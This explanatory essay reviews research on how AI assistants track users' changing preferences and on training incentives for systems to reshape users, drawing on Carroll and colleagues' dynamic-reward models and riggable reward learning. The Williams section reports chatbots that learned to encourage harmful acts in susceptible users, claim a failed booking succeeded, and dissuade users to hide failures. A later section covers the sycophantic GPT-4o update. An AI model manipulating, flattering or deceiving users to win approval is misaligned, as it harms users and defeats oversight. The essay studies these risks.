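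Their own prototype, CUPMem, checks every note that the news might affect and marks it "keep", "stale", "replace" or "unknown". The "unknown" label is useful here because a broken leg rules out cycling but doesn't show how the user now gets to work. With the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It still failed more than half the time when the user asked for something ordinary, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning the cycling or the leg.

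### Questions before acting, corrections afterwards

In February 2026, researchers at Meta and Princeton University described an assistant called PAHF in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. It works in three steps:

1. Before acting, it looks up notes that bear on the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, it asks the user and writes down the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
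3. If the user objects, a language model decides whether the objection contains anything worth remembering. The assistant then merges it into the most similar note, replacing the old text, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

In the paper's example, Kate tells the assistant that her favourite drink is Coke. It brings her a Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea then. The next time she is sleepy, it brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee. Both times, the assistant had no reason to ask what she wanted, because it had a note that seemed to answer the question.

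The paper argues that questions alone can't reveal a change like Kate's switch to coffee. If the assistant can settle every request from its notes, it sees the same things whether Kate changed her mind yesterday, last month or never, so nothing prompts it to ask.

However, the paper's proof lets the assistant ask questions only when its notes leave the answer in doubt. An assistant that always assumed some chance that the user had changed their mind would still check now and then, as with the weekly salad order. The proof therefore shows a problem with assistants being certain more than a limit on what questions can do.

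To test PAHF, the researchers simulated 20 online shoppers and 40 people who wanted objects fetched or put away at home or in the office. They let each assistant learn the users' preferences, then tested it without feedback. They then changed the preferences, let the assistant learn again, and retested it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed correctly.

| Version | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
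|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

On household tasks, the question-only version ended up performing worse than the version without memory. It had confident notes and rarely asked anything, even though it was often wrong. Luck may explain part of the gap, since the version without memory gained 12 points without learning anything, which suggests the new preferences were easier to guess.

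Asking questions worked better in the shopping tests, where the question-only version scored higher after the change than before it, and more than twice as high as the version without memory. Each product had several features, and a shopper would reject it for a single bad one, so the old notes may have left the assistant more to ask about.

After the household change, the assistant adapted mostly through corrections, and adding questions raised the score by only half a point. Questions mainly prevented mistakes early on, before the assistant knew the user. But the simulated users corrected the assistant reliably, and the shoppers' corrections named the exact feature that was wrong. Real users often don't correct mistakes, and an assistant that relies on corrections will keep serving those users the wrong drink.

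### How often life events change preferences

An assistant might avoid some of these mistakes by using events in the user's life to anticipate changes in their preferences. For example, someone who becomes a chief executive may lose patience with long philosophical discussions. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured how often events have such effects, then tested whether language models could infer them.

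In the human study, 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, on topics such as food, risk and working style. They also named something new they expected to do before the next survey and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

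Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition. The share depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 69.6% with a one-point threshold and 6.6% with a four-point threshold.

The figure also includes changes that the event didn't cause, because the calculation doesn't subtract the normal variation in people's ratings from one survey to the next. The participants were also unusual. All but one were between 18 and 39, and 139 of the 160 worked in data annotation or AI training. They reported on experiences they had planned, which probably differ from a divorce or a sudden illness.

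### Twenty-five models and outdated preferences

For the test, Li and colleagues used language models to generate six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Some life events in these conversations changed several related preferences at once. The user mentioned the event without saying what they now wanted, although later conversations sometimes gave further clues.

One simulated user, who runs a restaurant, asks for comforting stories after a breakup in September. Over the autumn, a fire at the restaurant and other events lead her to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt", and the model being tested must choose among five replies. One tells a story, which is what she used to want, another gives her three steps for the next day, and the rest offer questions to reflect on, quick tips and sympathy.

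Li and colleagues first showed each candidate question, without the full history, to five models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They kept a question only if all five got it wrong, which left 4,245 of about 45,000. This removed questions that a model could answer from the replies alone, but left many in which the most tempting reply was wrong. Ten of the 25 models then scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

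| Developer | Percentage of questions each model answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8), 3.7 Sonnet (47.8), Opus 4 (45.1), Sonnet 4.5 (34.0), 3.5 Haiku (32.5), Sonnet 4 (32.2), 3.5 Sonnet (29.8), Haiku 4.5 (23.0) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2), 3 Pro (40.9), 3 Flash (25.8), 2.0 Flash (24.7), 2.5 Pro (22.8), 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9), 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5), 2.5 Flash (15.7), 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1) |
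| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6), GPT-4.1 (19.5), o3 (16.5), o1 (16.0), o4-mini (15.3), o3-mini (14.9), GPT-5 (13.5), GPT-5 mini (12.5) |

The scores depend as much on the filter as on the models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% when Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five filtering models got wrong.

When they made errors, all 25 models favoured outdated preferences. On average, 29.2% of a model's errors fell on the outdated reply, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The excess came mainly from the questions that o3 generated, where the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's.

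Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the gap was similar for all three question generators. But the models averaged only 27.9% even on unchanged preferences, so most of the difficulty did not come from the changes.

To find out what the models were missing, Li and colleagues gave two newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences. They varied what each model could read:

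| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Limiting the history to the relevant conversations didn't help, so the models weren't simply missing the evidence in a long text. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra had failed to infer many of the changes. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 4 Argon, which also gained almost 5 points from an irrelevant sentence about clearing an email inbox.

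People could usually infer the new preference. Three annotators read the user's earlier preference and what the user had said about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models', though, because Li and colleagues told them which preference to consider.

Both models did worse when they took notes, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why. A note-taker has to select what to record before the question is available. If it records the fire but not what the fire implies, the later reader has less information for answering the question.

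### Valid preferences in the wrong situation

An assistant can suggest the wrong dinner for different reasons. If it failed to store or retrieve the fact that the user is vegetarian, better storage or search would help. If it has a record that the user loves long restaurant meals but doesn't account for their newborn baby, it has failed to infer that such meals are probably impractical now. If it orders the user's favourite curry for a visiting toddler, it has applied a preference that is still valid to the wrong person.

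Searching a user's message history does little to help an assistant infer that a preference has changed, because a message about a life event such as a fire doesn't resemble a question about how to encourage someone. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten messages that best matched the question, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 42%. One standard search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random would have.

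*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models set aside a valid preference when it should not guide the answer. It uses 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same remembered preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The models tested were Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and Grok 4.6.

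When the models chose from four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 3.6% (Grok 4.6) to 18.3% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of pairs. The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. These figures exclude pairs in which a model hedged by offering one suggestion that followed the preference and another that didn't.

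In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market counter. In one they can afford it, and in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. When credit was short, Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee if it was choosing among prepared replies. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

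A language model judge marked this answer as a failure, but somebody who really drinks only one kind of coffee might agree with the answer. The reported success rates may therefore be somewhat too low. There is still a wide gap between recognising a suitable reply and writing one, which better instructions narrowed but did not close. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to separate whether a preference is true from whether it applies, its success rate in free writing rose from 17.9% to 26.8%.

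Assistants that keep notes can be better at tracking changes in a user's preferences but worse at judging which preferences apply in which context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied preferences about the assistant's own behaviour, such as whether it should ask before sending a message, using four simulated users modelled on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Assistants that kept a file of notes chose correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for assistants without memory. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, assistants with notes got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for those without memory. For example, one user asked in a personal conversation to deal with one task at a time. The assistant recorded this as a general rule and followed it at work, where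 the user wanted something else.

### Inferring a change that never happened

An assistant that takes life events seriously may also wrongly assume that a user's preferences have changed. The human data from *HorizonBench* suggests that this mistake would be common. In the events that counted as changing preferences, an average of 2.61 of the six related ratings moved by at least three points. The chance of such a shift in any one related preference is therefore about 0.175 × 2.61 / 6, or 8%, excluding events after which only one rating or all six moved.

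Suppose the meal assistant's user has long preferred salad and mentions a new job. If the assistant then puts the chance that the user now wants burgers at 8%, it should keep suggesting salad. If the user then picks a burger, the probability rises to 39%, and a second burger raises it to 82%. The news about the job makes the assistant quicker to respond to new evidence. Some events deserve much more weight. A diagnosis of coeliac disease, for example, should immediately change what the assistant suggests for lunch.

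Current tests mostly reward assistants for finding changes. Every scenario in *STALE* contains a note that has become invalid, so an assistant that threw out too many notes could still score well. *HorizonBench* includes unchanged preferences, but Li and colleagues don't report how many errors on those questions came from assuming a change that hadn't happened. In 109 of the 200 questions they gave the two newer models, a life event was the only evidence that the preference had changed, so an assistant that sensibly waited for more evidence would get those questions wrong.

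Real users complain when assistants read too much into a passing state. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One person's companion still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. Another person didn't want it to keep a temporary mood, and said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". A third objected to being treated as introverted in every situation. An expiry date would help with the cold, the mood and the broken leg, since the user may well go back to cycling once the leg heals.

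An assistant that is cautious about discarding old preferences can keep relying on outdated ones. *TRACE* (2026) describes a memory system that discards an old preference only after confirming that new evidence invalidates it. In one case, a user who had liked familiar, predictable outings began exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. The system stored both facts but never confirmed the change, so it still relied on the old preference when the user asked about a rigidly scheduled six-hour tour.

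When the evidence is this mixed, the assistant can mark the note as uncertain and ask a neutral question, such as "What would you like for dinner this week?", instead of suggesting comfort food because the user has a stressful new job.

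## When the learner changes the person

If an assistant suggests comfort food whenever its user is stressed, the user may come to want it. The assistant's note that the user wants comfort food when stressed would then be correct, partly because the assistant acted on it. Some influence of this kind is unavoidable, because people get used to what a system offers them. The more serious worry is that training could reward a system for changing people in whatever way raises its score.

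### Why later approval can reward influence

The argument for this worry has five premises:

1. Developers train a system to earn as much approval as possible over some period, including approval that comes late in the period.
2. People give more approval in some states of mind than in others, even for the same service.
3. The system's actions affect which state of mind a person ends up in.
4. The period is long enough for the extra approval to repay the cost of bringing about the change.
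5. The reward doesn't count the change itself as a cost.

If all five hold, the policy that earns the most approval is one that changes the person. The system needs no intent to manipulate people, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. This creates an incentive to change the person, but a real system might not act on it, because training doesn't always find the highest-scoring policy.

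Suppose the restaurants near the meal assistant's user make excellent burgers and dull salads. A user who loves salad will keep giving middling ratings, where a burger lover would give high ones. Recommending burgers for a few weeks would lower the ratings at first, but they would rise above their old level if the user came to like burgers. In another version of Alice's story, Carroll and colleagues have her assistant learn that soothing her worries about health earns more satisfaction than encouraging good habits, and she ends up content with a way of eating that would have horrified her at the start.

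### Dynamic-reward Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and one fixed reward function. The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge outcomes, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts:

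- the possible states of the world, s;
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ;
- the system's possible actions, a;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next pair (s, θ) after an action;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

An action can change both the world and the person who judges it. Two versions of the same person can score the same event differently, so the designer has to choose which version's scores to use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually add up clicks or other signs of engagement as they happen, so they score each moment by the person's preferences at the time.

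In the model, a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of cognitive states they go through, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. If Bob would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway because of a friend, that change doesn't count as the system's influence.

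This definition is deliberately broad and includes side effects that don't raise the reward. It also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is easier to define for a chatbot that can stay silent than for a news feed that must show something.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His scores are:

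| | System does nothing | System shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob hates his first exposure to a conspiracy theory, but the new Bob judges every later exposure and is delighted. Over n steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10n, while showing him a conspiracy theory at every step earns −100 + 100(n − 1).

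| Number of steps | Leaving Bob alone | Always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob gives the system a higher score once it plans at least three steps ahead. The ten exposures in the last row would score −1,000 by Bob's original standards.

Even if the new Bob really is that happy, saying that the system has done him a favour assumes that 100 points from one version of Bob mean as much as 100 from the other. A second example from the same paper makes that assumption look doubtful. In one cognitive state, a person gives inaction 5 points and an intrusive action 0. The action shifts them into a second state, in which they give inaction 25 and the action 20. Both versions prefer inaction by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while acting twice and then stopping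 earns 45. The system earns more only because the person scores both options 20 points higher in the second state.

Bob also cannot protect himself by exaggerating his scores. If he scored the first exposure low enough to cancel all the later gains, the conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each could keep exaggerating more to offset the other, without end.

### Short and long planning horizons

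Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Theorem 1 in the same paper covers a wider class of cases. It assumes that the person has two possible cognitive states, that actions have deterministic results, and that one action permanently switches the person from the first state to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it can without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch, given a long enough period.

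This is because the switch causes a limited loss, while the gain keeps accumulating. If the change loses 1,000 units and then earns one extra unit per step, the gain makes up for the loss after about 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can return to his original state, and it doesn't show that the learner would discover the switch during training.

Stopping the system from planning so far ahead is a natural response, but it removes only some incentives to influence people. A system that considers only the next step has no reason to accept a reward of −100 from Bob now for the sake of later rewards. It can still gain immediate reward from influencing someone. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations.

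Suppose a trusting user's engagement is worth 2 for news and 3 for clickbait, but at most 1 for anything shown just after clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead plans news first and clickbait second, for a total of 5 instead of at most 4. If it makes a new two-step plan before each choice, it shows news every time, because clickbait is always the second step.

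Lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows but then has time to learn that addicted users watch more.

It isn't always clear how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation separately but scored it by how long the user's whole session lasted. A system like this can learn which videos lead to longer sessions, even though it chooses only one at a time.

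### Steering the answer instead of the person

A system can also gain by influencing the answers it learns from, without changing what anyone wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. The banker goal is easier to satisfy and earns 10 points, while the doctor goal earns 1.

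If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose their own goal by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is *riggable*, because the learner's actions change which reward function it ends up with on average. If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour, the process is *uninfluenceable*, because the answer depends only on facts outside the child's control.

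A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't improve the odds of "banker" by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice still decides the result.

An agent can benefit from changing its rewards even if the change leaves each reward function equally likely. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent can first swap the rewards so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. The agent can expect to earn more by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

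Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. The agent lost 0.1 points for each move. Until it asked a parent, it weighted the two goals equally. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent knew | What it did | Score by its own learned goal | Score by the mother's answer | Best score by the mother's answer |
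|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each was equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent walked to its mother to hear an answer it already knew, because the answer didn't count until she gave it. In the second, it avoided a question whose answer would have lowered its score. The meal assistant would be rigging its own learning if it asked about tomorrow's lunch only when the user was hungry, because hungry users choose burgers, which are easy to order.

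The paper's remedy is to define the goal by what the person *would have* said under some fixed policy, whatever the system actually does. For example, an agent might have to pursue the goal that somebody would have written down an hour later if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can forge a note, but doing so teaches it nothing about what the person would have written. In the grid, this version of the agent achieved the best scores in the table.

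This remedy is hard to reconcile with the need to keep listening to people who change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. A goal based on a world without the assistant would also leave out anything the user learned from using it, such as that they like soup.

### Simulated recommender systems

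Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether recommenders would act on such incentives. They simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle and moved over time towards the content the users expected to see. Users chose more consistently in some regions of the circle, which made high engagement easier to achieve. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users' tastes into those regions.

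The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over time. They also trained a long-term version with a penalty for unwanted shifts in users' tastes. Its reward included how much users would have valued the same items with their initial tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

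| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes formed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender pushed users' tastes into one region. It got the most engagement, but users would have disliked its choices, on balance, by their original standards. The short-term recommender pushed tastes the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, users would have liked the choices, on balance, by those same standards, but engagement fell by about 30%. That improvement isn't surprising, since the penalised recommender trained on the same measures that the researchers used to judge it.

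Designers of real systems can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer tastes from past choices and predict how they would change. Recommenders trained with this network showed the same pattern. But the simulation can't show how common the problem is, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a recommender would act on the incentive. They also warn that real people's tastes change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones.

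### Language models that targeted susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. Other language models simulated the users.

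In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to provide it. The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, with backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It also learned to treat the two groups differently when the backgrounds didn't say that anyone was gullible.

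Such targeting is hard to detect with average scores. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

Filtering the training data sometimes replaced one harmful behavior with another. In one task, a chatbot's booking tool failed in a way users couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to tell them that it had made the booking. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

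Most of these results show a system exploiting people as they already are. The simulated therapy users, for example, wanted encouragement before the chatbot said anything. A third setting comes closer to changing someone to win later approval. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

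The study had no real users, partly for ethical reasons. The models also date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about what this kind of feedback rewards than about how current chatbots behave. But companies were already training on ratings from real users, and one soon reported a problem.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a new version of the model GPT-4o. It had added users' ratings to the reward used to train this version. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

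Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes to training "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Some testers had found the model slightly "off" before its release, but OpenAI went ahead because users in comparison trials liked it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

This is evidence that optimising for people's approval can make a widely used system behave in ways its developer doesn't want. It resembles the clickbait example more than Bob's, since the responses pleased users immediately and OpenAI blamed a failure to consider how users' interactions would develop. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Cursor's Composer, from 2026, is a weaker parallel because it avoided risky edits in ways that didn't require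 any change in what programmers wanted.

### Lasting change in real people

The recommender and chatbot experiments used simulated people, and OpenAI's account describes a model's behaviour. None of them shows that a system changed real people's preferences in a way that lasted after they stopped using it.

Studies of people support parts of the argument. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites experiments in which changing what people saw online affected their moods, beliefs and preferences. Williams and colleagues point to a study in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about facts and computer code. Merely choosing an option can also make people value it more. These findings show that people can be influenced, but not that training leads a system to change their preferences for its own reward. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody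 had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

A convincing test would randomly assign people to systems trained on different rewards, or to no system. Researchers would ask about their preferences before and after the period of use, and again some months later. Repeating questions, as in Birnbaum's experiments, would help rule out careless answers. If people's preferences shifted in the direction that made a system's reward easier to obtain, and the shift lasted, that would be much stronger evidence than any simulation.

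### Teaching and therapy

Good teachers and therapists change people too, and people often go to them for that reason. A music teacher may give a pupil a love of Bach that the pupil didn't ask for. A ban on all influence would exclude much of what makes such help valuable, and the test that uses doing nothing as its baseline can't distinguish a good teacher from a propagandist.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point with a second story that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. A nudge from her AI personal trainer to go and exercise scores −100, but once she is energised, nudges score +100 and silence scores −100. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of the trainer. Yet no formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can recommend both nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone, because the two cases are mathematically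 the same. Some people would side with the tired Diana, who may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.

The numbers don't show how the change comes about. A trainer who tells Diana the truth and lets her switch off the nudges treats her differently from one who frightens her with invented health risks. Designers could include such facts in the model, but they would have to decide which ones matter and how to measure them.

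The source of the reward also matters. If developers reward an AI maths tutor for its pupils' scores on an independent exam, the tutor has an incentive to change what the pupils know, but gains nothing by making them easier to please. If developers instead reward it for the pupils' satisfaction, it may get more reward by setting easy problems and praising the answers.

Therapy seldom has anything like an exam to check whether it helped. A patient may arrive wanting only reassurance and later be grateful that the therapist challenged them. Another may be just as grateful to a chatbot that has made them dependent on it, and both would give positive ratings.

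## Which version of the person should count

A designer who wants an assistant to serve someone for months or years has to decide which version of that person should judge the help. Carroll and colleagues show how hard this is with two cases, each involving a patient who rates the help after they have changed. The patients' earlier selves might have judged it very differently.

For health reasons, Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but she later asked it for a burger. She gave the earlier instruction to block requests like this one, which she foresaw, but she now wants the burger.

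Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if the life wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. He would then become a poet and hate it, whereas if the assistant leaves him alone, he will go on wanting to be one.

### Eight objectives

When different versions of a person score the same events differently, an objective specifies whose scores the system should add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and work out the best policy for Derek under each. The entries for Alice follow from the same definitions.

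| Objective | What the system maximises | Derek | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score, by the person at that step | Leaves him alone | Orders the burger, but may first soothe her worries about health |
| Final reward | Every step's score, by the person at the end | Pushes him into poetry, then lets him stop at the last step | Makes her easy to please by the end, however much she minds on the way |
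| Initial reward | Every step's score, by the person at the start | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there | Refuses the burger for good |
| Natural-shift reward | Each step's score, by the person they would have been without the system | Pushes him into poetry | Orders the burger if she would probably have changed her mind anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's changes as they would have been | Leaves him alone | Avoids anything that might affect her tastes |
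| Myopic reward | The next step's score, by the person now | Pushes him into poetry | Orders the burger |
| Privileged reward | Every step's score, by one version the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Only policies that every version rates at least as highly as no help | Leaves him alone | Offers a compromise, if there is one |

Initial reward ignores later preferences, so it gives a system no direct reason to change them, but it can still lead the system to do so. The best way to satisfy Derek's ambition is to turn him into somebody who regrets it. Natural-shift reward has the same problem, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Final reward counts years that Derek hated at the time as good, because once he stops writing, he longs to be a poet again and looks back on those years with approval.

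Real-time reward works well in Derek's case because it includes the poet's misery at every step. But optimizing the same objective turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

The natural-shift calculation weights each version of the person by how likely it would have been without the system. Suppose that without the assistant, Alice would have had a 30% chance of giving up her diet by now. The dieting Alice scores a burger at −5, and the other Alice scores it at +5. The burger is worth 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2, so the assistant refuses. This protects Alice from being talked out of her diet, but it gives no weight to anything the assistant helped her learn.

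Existing methods resemble some of these objectives, although their developers seldom describe choosing an objective as choosing between versions of a person. Recommender systems trained on engagement over time come close to real-time reward. Standard training on people's comparisons of chatbot replies resembles final reward if each word is a step, because people judge a reply after reading it, but it resembles myopic reward if each reply is a step.

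Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious objective. A policy π passes if, for every version θ that the system could bring about:

Expected score of π by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by θ

From the policies that pass, the system picks one where any change that helps one version of the person would hurt another. Suppose the dieting Alice scores a salad at 5, a chicken wrap at 2 and a burger at −5. The later Alice scores them at −1, 3 and 5, and both score getting no help at 0. Only the wrap scores above 0 for both, so the assistant orders that. The rule never adds one version's scores to another's, so neither Alice can gain by exaggerating.

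It can also support a large change in someone's life. In another example from the paper, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

The drawback is that every version of the person has a veto, including versions that only manipulation would produce. Carroll and colleagues tried all eight objectives on five small examples and marked the results as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Only unambiguous desirability and constrained real-time reward never produced a result marked undesirable, but mostly because they left things as they were. That makes them poorly suited to tutoring or therapy, which are meant to change people.

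### Reward lock-in

Reward lock-in occurs when a system holds a person to their earlier preferences despite later changes of mind. Suppose developers record what Charlie, a therapy chatbot's user, wants at the start, when he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought. They then train the chatbot to maximise reward based on these preferences over long conversations. The chatbot will encourage those patterns even if Charlie would soon have begun to question them.

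A system can also prevent a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever they do. One player starts out caring only about delivering soups. A robot that maximises this initial preference has a reason to stop the player from putting an onion in a pot, because the player might come to enjoy it. A robot that maximises real-time reward would instead block the plates until the player took up handling onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions can earn more reward.

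Retraining on new answers helps if the system failed to notice that a person had changed. It may not help if the system prevented the change, because the person will still give the old answers. Suppose Alice would normally have a 10% chance each month of deciding that her diet was too strict, but an assistant that constantly praises the diet cuts this to 1%. After six months, the chance that she has changed her mind is 6% instead of 47%. When the developers ask again, she will probably give the same answers, which will train the next version to keep praising the diet.

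### Four philosophers on changing selves

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted to be a poet, regardless of how he might feel about it later, and that he no longer wants this. If people had equal reason to satisfy the desires from every part of their lives, he would still have a reason to write poems, which is hard to believe. By the same reasoning, Alice's instruction loses its force if she no longer cares about what motivated it.

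Parfit also describes a case that points the other way. A young Russian nobleman signs a document giving the land he will inherit to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. Alice asked her assistant for a similar promise. The main objection is that the older man has to live with the result. If earlier selves could bind people this tightly, nobody could escape a bad rule they had made for themselves.

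Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes deciding by a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Suppose Derek's past self scores life as a poet at 6, his present self at 10 and his future self at −10. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 1.6, so he should become a poet. If the present and future selves swap weights, the average is −0.4, and he shouldn't.

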